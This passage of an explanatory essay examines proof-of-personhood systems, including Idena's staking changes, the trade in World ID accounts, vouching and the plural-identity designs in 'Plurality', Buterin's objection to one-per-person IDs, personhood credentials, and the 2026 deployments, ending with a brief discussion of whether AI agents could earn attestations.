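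### Idena turns to staking

The accounts outside pools used their majority to change the rules. In *IIP-4*, midenaio (2022) proposed paying part of the rewards in proportion to each account's stake raised to the power 0.9. This is called sublinear staking, because a stake ten times as large earns only about 7.9 times as much. Voting power stayed the same. Puppeteers cashed out whatever they could, so their accounts had small stakes and would earn less.

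The formula still favours people with many accounts. A stake of 10,000 coins has a weight of 3,981 in one account, but a combined weight of about 6,310 when spread over 100 accounts. The proposal describes this as an advantage, because pools would have to lock up money in every account.

That July, *IIP-5* (midenaio, 2022) extended the rule to the rewards for running nodes. Idena had weakened the puppeteers by giving up equal rewards. In a simulation of one period, the share of rewards going to members who ran their own nodes outside pools rose from 5.5% to 21.6%, while the share going to the largest pools' nodes fell from 47% to 32%. All of the independent members' gain went to those with stakes above 500 coins. Those with less received 44 coins on average instead of 46, while the three with the largest stakes received 3,655 each instead of 49.

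The Indonesian pool and the network of unknown origin both shut down after the staking rules changed. The token's price had also been falling, so the new rules may not have been the only cause. Idena was still using sublinear staking in March 2025, according to its Gitcoin grant application, *IDENA* (2025).

### Selling a World ID

Idena used puzzles, so its percentages are weak evidence about iris systems. Its pools grew partly because they saved money on nodes, which World ID holders do not run. Its workers could solve puzzles at home, whereas everyone who registers for World ID has to visit an Orb. But World ID shares Idena's central weakness, since an iris scan also cannot show who controls the account afterwards. World ID was easier to exploit in one way, because a buyer needed the seller only once, while Idena's operators needed their workers again every few weeks.

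People were selling Worldcoin IDs before the official launch. According to The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023), people in China, where Worldcoin was unavailable, were buying IDs from Cambodia and Africa for as little as $30. Worldcoin acknowledged "a few hundred instances" among more than 1.7 million sign-ups, but that count includes only the cases it had noticed. Sellers had let the Orb send their ID to someone else's app. The company changed its sign-up process and replaced its fixed QR codes with ones that keep changing.

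A year later, the reporters Sun and Chia (2024) watched the trade in person. Their article, *Queues spotted in S’pore as people get their eyes scanned for cryptocurrency*, describes six days of visits to a Singapore shopping mall, where migrant workers made up most of the queue for the Orb. Agents helped them create accounts, then took over the accounts and tokens for about 45 Singapore dollars each. The workers had heard that the tokens were worth less than 100 dollars, but one of the reporters signed up and was offered about 200 dollars' worth. "No one is forced into this," one worker told them. Wong (2024) reports in *7 under police probe for allegedly buying and selling Worldcoin accounts* that police arrested five people that August and were investigating seven by September. Neither article estimates how many accounts were sold.

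Buterin proposed letting people register again, which would cancel the ID they had sold. Buyers would then pay little, just as they would for a Soul that its owner could reclaim through community recovery. But this works only if sellers understand what the ID is and can reach an Orb. Buterin thought regular token payments would give people a reason to learn about the system and reclaim their IDs, though he recognised that buyers might threaten sellers who did so. Worldcoin promised in March 2023 that a second scan would recover an ID, but as far as Ohlhaver and colleagues knew, it had not introduced this by December.

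Buterin acknowledged that re-registration does not prevent rentals. Idena already let people close an account and start again, and puppeteering spread there after the project made sales unattractive. Someone who is paid after every session has little reason to take the account back. Ohlhaver and colleagues therefore warn that the trade in World IDs may lead to puppeteering, since buyers who can no longer rely on a one-time purchase may start paying people regularly.

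Renting accounts is most harmful in elections. Some voting software lets people secretly replace a vote they have sold, but this fails if the buyer has held the key since registration. To prevent that, Buterin suggested that four randomly chosen local people take part in each registration. He thought social-graph systems might prevent this better, because local people already register one another.

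Worldcoin has since tried to check that the person using an ID is the one who registered it. It was testing a face check in autumn 2024, when ID sales appeared to have continued, according to The Defiant's *worldcoin pilots face auth account verification to prevent fraud*. Singal (2026) reported in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that in October 2026 the project added checks for banks that confirm a live person is present. A face check can stop a buyer who has only the key, but not an operator whose workers turn up whenever the system asks for them, as workers on Idena did.

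Services can also limit how much use an operator gets from each recruit. *Personhood credentials* (2024) predicts that if one credential can open unlimited accounts, "authentication farms" will appear, in which people verify accounts and hand them over to AI. *Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes a system for anonymous access to websites, based on the EU's digital ID, that would give each person a limited number of tokens per period. The system cannot tell a rented token from one that a person has lent to their own software, but with a limit of one, people who rent out their token could not visit the site themselves during that period. EU wallets do not yet enforce such a limit, because users can hold several pseudonyms. Even a strict limit would not prevent an operator from hiring more people.

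### Have people farmed vouching systems too?

People have also sold accounts verified by vouching, though the evidence is much thinner than for iris scans. BrightID's developers had seen people sell their accounts because they did not know what the accounts were. The developers answered that a seller could go back to the player who had verified them, and that player would cancel the old account and approve a new one. The new account would not work until the old verification expired, which in one funding application happened just before each new round. To discourage rentals, the developers suggested limiting how many applications each person could join, so that people would choose the ones they wanted for themselves. But a buyer could still offer more than a place was worth to its owner.

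Proof of Humanity combines vouching with video. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite evidence submitted to its online court that one profile was involved in sock-puppeteering. Idena also relied on a weak form of vouching, in which newcomers needed an invitation from a member. Members earned rewards for successful invitations, so an operator with a few accounts could be paid to invite recruits.

None of this gives a rate for vouching systems to compare with Idena's 40%. BrightID was also still tiny in 2020, so attackers had less to gain from it. Its few known cases are therefore poor evidence that vouching resists puppeteers.

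Vouching may share this weakness, because a hired worker is a real person whose friends can truthfully vouch for them. Each recruit therefore brings the attacker new links to honest users. Ohlhaver and colleagues suggest requiring attestations from people who are unlikely to be talking to each other. This would make it harder for one recruiter to sign up a whole village whose members vouch only for each other. It would do less to stop a recruiter who hires people with a job, a family and a church, because they already have separate groups to vouch for them.

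## 2024 to 2026: intersecting identities in "Plurality" and in working systems

Weyl and Tang's *Plurality* came out in the same year as the Idena study. Its chapter "Identity and Personhood" cites the study as a reason not to build on biometrics alone. It then sets out an alternative in which a person's many ties to others replace an eye scan, and tries to show that this could work worldwide.

### The dilemma for biometrics

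Each time a resident requests a government service through Aadhaar, they give their Aadhaar number and a fingerprint, which the system compares with its records before returning a yes or no. A stolen number is of little use without the matching fingerprint, but whoever runs the database can track a person across services. Aadhaar covers more than 99% of Indians and has a key role in a monthly ration that over 800 million people receive. Activists worry about how such records could affect the country's Muslims.

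Weyl and Tang describe World ID as scanning the eye only at enrolment. This protects privacy but lets a thief or a buyer use the account. A biometric system therefore has to accept either surveillance or a market in accounts. They also warn of a single point of failure, because if AI and better printing one day produce eyes that fool the scanner, every account becomes doubtful at once.

The choice between surveillance and sale has become less stark since then. Surveillance depends on a central operator seeing every check, but a phone can do some of the checking instead. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes how World ID works on Zoom. The system compares the Orb's picture of the user's face, which stays on the user's phone, with a live selfie and with frames from the call. If all three match, a badge appears for 24 hours, or for up to 30 days if the employer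 prefers. Other designs require more trust. According to *BioBind* (2026), World has drafted a method in which a sealed part of a cloud server sees the raw face image and signs the result. Hired workers could still pass both checks.

### Identity as an intersection

*Plurality* builds on the earlier idea of identity as an intersection of social ties, and adds that people recognise each other mostly by what they have done together, not by their irises. Weyl and Tang claim five benefits. The approach is comprehensive and redundant, since someone proving their age could turn to a school, a doctor, old friends or the government. It respects privacy, because these people and institutions learned the facts in the ordinary course of life. A service that needs more certainty can ask for more attestations, which they call progressive authentication. Security improves because a corrupt issuer harms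 only those who rely on it. People who lose a key can recover it through, say, three of five friends or institutions, or through community recovery.

The case is strongest for facts like age or employment and weaker for uniqueness, where Ford's objection to vouching still applies. Progressive authentication also works only if the issuers are independent, since ten attestations from one clique may provide little more evidence than one.

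Weyl and Tang admit that the chapter's privacy claim needs the most care. They borrow the idea of contextual integrity from the privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum, who holds that information should stay in the social setting it was meant for. It is fine for a doctor to know a patient's age, but if the patient uses the doctor's attestation to enter a bar, the bar may learn which clinic they attend. A zero-knowledge proof could hide the clinic, but it would also make it harder for the bar to judge whether the attestations come from independent sources. Weyl and Tang leave the remedy to their next chapter, on freedom of association, because they think the norms at stake belong to groups as well as individuals.

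The chapter is also less favorable to soulbound tokens than Weyl was in 2022. It places them at one extreme, for people who want public commitments, and verifiable credentials at the other, for people who want privacy. It presents the choice between the two as another unattractive trade-off.

### The arithmetic of 300 and 100,000 verifiers

Few people could judge the reliability of millions of schools, clubs and employers. The chapter offers two solutions. One is to use a limited number of large verifiers, so that any two people are likely to have some in common. The other is to rely on chains of trust, in which a friend of a friend, or an institution known to another institution, vouches for a stranger.

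Weyl and Tang illustrate the method of shared verifiers with a world of 10 billion people who each have 100 memberships. Two people who meet need at least five in common. If memberships are random, they say, there could be 300 verifiers and a pair would fall short only once in several million. In fact two people would share 100 × 100 / 300 ≈ 33 on average, and the chance of sharing fewer than five is

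*P* = Σ C(100, *j*) · C(200, 100 − *j*) / C(300, 100), for *j* = 0 to 4

which comes to about 1 in 10¹⁶. A failure rate of one in several million would allow nearly 500 verifiers. So the example is too cautious, but it also describes an odd world. With 300 verifiers, each would have 3.3 billion members on average, which is more like a giant internet platform than a church or a medium-sized business.

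The chapter then suggests that the number could be much higher, perhaps 100,000, because people who meet are rarely random strangers. That would be far too high for random strangers, who would share only 0.1 memberships on average. Nine pairs in ten would share none, and only about one pair in 16 million would share five, so the system would have to rely almost entirely on chains.

The chapter also miscalculates the size of these verifiers. It gives each one 100,000 participants, which would be right if everyone had a single membership. With 100 memberships per person, the average is 10 million, and reducing it to 100,000 would take 10 million verifiers. The conclusion still holds with that many. If each verifier dealt directly with 100,000 others, as the chapter imagines, it would be linked to only 1% of them, but if the links were random, any two verifiers would have about 1,000 intermediaries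 in common.

Chains between individuals are longer. Someone with 100 contacts could reach 100⁵, or 10 billion, people in five steps if no one shared contacts. Because people do share contacts, the usual estimate is about six steps. Such chains are easier to find than to rely on. If each link is sound 95% of the time, a chain of six links is sound about 74% of the time. With three independent chains, the chance that at least one is sound rises to 98%. But these figures assume that links fail by accident, and an attacker will look for the weakest ones.

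### People with few ties

Real memberships cluster, so two people in the same town may share a school, a clinic and an employer, and can then verify each other even when there are a great many verifiers. Weyl and Tang mention only this effect. Clustering also means that people who live far apart, or in separate communities within one city, share less than the random model predicts.

The chapter opens with a fictional refugee, Mulu, who applies for asylum in Europe. Her phone shows that 76 trusted sources confirm she built makeshift schools, and 41 people have signed testimonials that she keeps away from dangerous company. The system approves her. Mulu could draw on her public life as a respected figure at home. In the 300-verifier world, someone with ten memberships instead of 100 would share about three with a random stranger, and fewer than five with nearly 80% of strangers. If all ten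 were in one destroyed village, an official abroad might recognise none of them.

Software that detects fake accounts can make this worse. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) notes that well-known methods such as SybilGuard and SybilRank assume that honest users are well connected to one another. A real person with only two contacts does not fit this pattern. Making exceptions for such people is risky, because earlier research showed that attacks at the edge of a network defeat some of these methods.

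### Buterin's case against one ID per person

In June 2025 Buterin published *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?*, which gives a different reason to prefer plural identity. He argues that a one-per-person system would do harm even if it worked perfectly, with zero-knowledge proofs hiding every link between a user's accounts.

An ordinary person today can open about five Google accounts and keep one for things they would not say under their own name. If social media companies accept only a one-per-person ID, most will give each user a single account, and people will lose the spare one. The proofs do not help against coercion either. Anyone who learns the secret *s* can compute H(*s*, app) for every application and find all of its owner's accounts. A government could demand the secret, and an employer could make it a condition of the job. A limit of five identities would hardly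 be better, since the coercer would know to ask for all five.

Buterin still wants identities to cost something, and to be expensive in bulk. Someone with ten times the resources can buy ten times the votes, and each vote is worth ten times as much to them because they have ten times as much at stake, so their total gain is 100 times as large. He concludes that *N* identities should cost *N*², the same rule as in quadratic voting. If the first cost $1, five would cost $25 and 1,000 would cost $1 million.

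No system could charge these prices directly, because it would need a one-per-person record to tell that a $3 identity was someone's second. Buterin's answer is "pluralistic identity", a regime in which no single issuer dominates. It can be explicit, as when communities attest to their members, or implicit, as when services accept passports, phone numbers and various company accounts. Most people have a few of these and find each further one harder to get, so the cost rises steeply without anyone setting it. This works against a person acting alone, but the cost of hiring other people as puppets still rises roughly in proportion to their number.

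IPTF, an Ethereum group that works on privacy for institutions, has built a proof of concept that cites the *N*² rule but does not implement it. Each identity requires a refundable deposit of 0.1 ETH, so ten identities cost ten times as much as one. The group also plans to require three vouches for each newcomer and let each member give only two in a lifetime. An attacker with *T* fakes could therefore add at most 2*T* more, since each new fake would use three vouches and bring two. The same limit would apply to honest members, so a community of 1,000 could never grow beyond 3,000.

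Buterin thinks plural identity fails once any one form of ID nears 100% market share, because services can then demand it from everyone. He considers this the biggest risk from projects that try to be universal. But he still hopes, as he did in 2023, that these projects will merge with social graphs and supply millions of starting accounts. The two positions are compatible only if a project like World ID grows large enough to seed the graph and then stops being the one credential everyone must have.

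### Personhood credentials and the 2026 framework

Many researchers would rather improve one-per-person credentials than replace them. In August 2024, 32 of them, from institutions including OpenAI, Microsoft, MIT and Harvard, proposed "personhood credentials", which prove that the holder is a real person and reveal nothing else. According to MIT Media Lab's *How personhood credentials could help prove you're a human online*, the idea relies on AI's inability at the time to break the best cryptography or pass as a person offline. Getting a credential therefore involves an offline step. Tobin South, one of the researchers, says in MIT's *3 Questions* that people will have to appear in person or have a relationship with the government, such as a tax number.

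For isolated people, personhood credentials have a clear advantage over vouching, because they require only an issuer that will accept the person, not friends in the system. To protect privacy, the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Balancing online trustworthiness and anonymity with personhood credentials* requires that issuers and services be unable to trace a person's activity by default, even if they pool their records. The proposal allows many issuers, each giving at most one credential per person. Someone with credentials from three issuers might have three identities, which is close to what Buterin wants.

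*Clear Human Web* would base its tokens on the EU's digital ID, leaving governments to establish that each person is unique. The issuer signs the tokens without seeing them, a technique called a blind signature, so it cannot recognise one that a browser later spends. The paper treats one visitor per person on each site as the optimum, while Buterin treats much the same limit as the danger. Their disagreement is less about cryptography than about whether people should be able to have a second identity.

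In *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) combine two kinds of credential. They use personhood credentials, which trusted authorities issue, to show that someone is unique, and relationship credentials, which people issue to each other, for reputation. They define what a perfectly trustworthy go-between would do with both, then give efficient protocols meant to achieve the same without one. They thereby concede Ford's point, since nobody's friends have to rule out a second account. But uniqueness then depends on authorities, a dependence *Plurality* aimed to reduce. How serious this is depends on who the authorities are. In *Proof of Personhood in Action*, Linux Foundation Decentralized Trust's demonstration of the same pairing, companies, universities and communities issue the personhood credentials, and each vouches for uniqueness only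 among its own members.

### Systems in use in 2026

World ID has far more users than the other systems. By July 2026 more than 39 million people had joined World's network and more than 18 million of them had visited an Orb, according to The Block's *World Foundation raises $52.5 million in WLD token sale with one-year lockup*. That is well under 1% of the world's population, so the near-monopoly Buterin fears is still remote globally, though a single employer or website could already require World ID.

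World no longer requires every user to have an iris scan. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that users can now verify themselves with a selfie, a government ID or an Orb, and that each service decides which it requires. Authorities have also objected to how World recruits people. According to Torpey, a Kenyan court ordered it to delete biometric data in 2025, and a Philippine regulator told it to stop. Both found that the free tokens had undermined users' consent.

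Circles, which Buterin cites as a live example of social-graph identity, is about 1/700 the size of the Orb-verified part of World. In its quarterly report, Gnosis (2026) counted 25,391 "registered humans" at the end of June, up from 15,616 three months earlier. Of these, 8,859 were regularly creating the coins they were entitled to. That count leaves out blacklisted accounts, so the trust graph is evidently not the only defence. In July, Gnosis decided to spin off the main app built on Circles, with a team of ten.

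Under Circles' published rules, each account can create one coin an hour, and every coin loses 7% of its value a year. Inviting someone costs 96 coins, of which the newcomer receives 48. An attacker who invites a fake account therefore loses 48 coins, as many as the fake account can create in two days. The fee slows attackers, but the stronger protection is that a fake account's coins have value only to people who trust that account, directly or through others.

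Human Passport, formerly Gitcoin Passport, comes closest to Buterin's implicit kind of plural identity. Users collect "stamps" for separate checks, and a score of 20 usually qualifies a user as human, though each service can set its own threshold. If attackers defeat one check, the others still count. In January 2026, according to Passport's *Stamp re-weight* (2026), the project raised its biometric stamp from 5 points to 6 and added one worth 2.8 points for a history of playing games on Steam. It retired the stamps for Idena and for BrightID, a pioneer of vouching, citing low activity and recurring verification problems. Most of the other changes concerned accounts with companies, which are a weak substitute for the churches and workplaces in *Plurality*.

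### Can AI agents earn attestations?

Weyl and Tang argue that one technical advance could defeat iris scanning but is unlikely to defeat messages, meetings and shared work at once. AI may be such an advance for ties that exist only online. *Clear Human Web* cites an experiment in which 4,600 people could not detect self-presentations written by a language model. In another, judges compared a person with a model that had a humanlike persona, and took the model for the human 73% of the time. Video calls, which BrightID used for its verification parties, can also be faked. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25.6 million after a call on which every other participant was a deepfake, according to a World post that Torpey reproduces.

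This evidence is indirect, since none of these cases involved a program seeking a vouch. Passing for human in one conversation is easier than belonging to a community for years. But software can stay active for years with little effort, and one operator could run agents in hundreds of online groups at once, each with its own friends and history. Those friends' attestations would be sincere, which makes them harder to detect than forged ones. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) argues more generally that limits tied to a credential hold only to the extent that people cannot resell or share it and automated agents cannot generate it.

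Ties formed in person are much harder for an agent to earn. A choir, for example, can tell whether a member has turned up to sing. Communities could mark which of their attestations come from physical meetings, and services could give those more weight, though this would put people who are housebound or whose friends are all online at some disadvantage.
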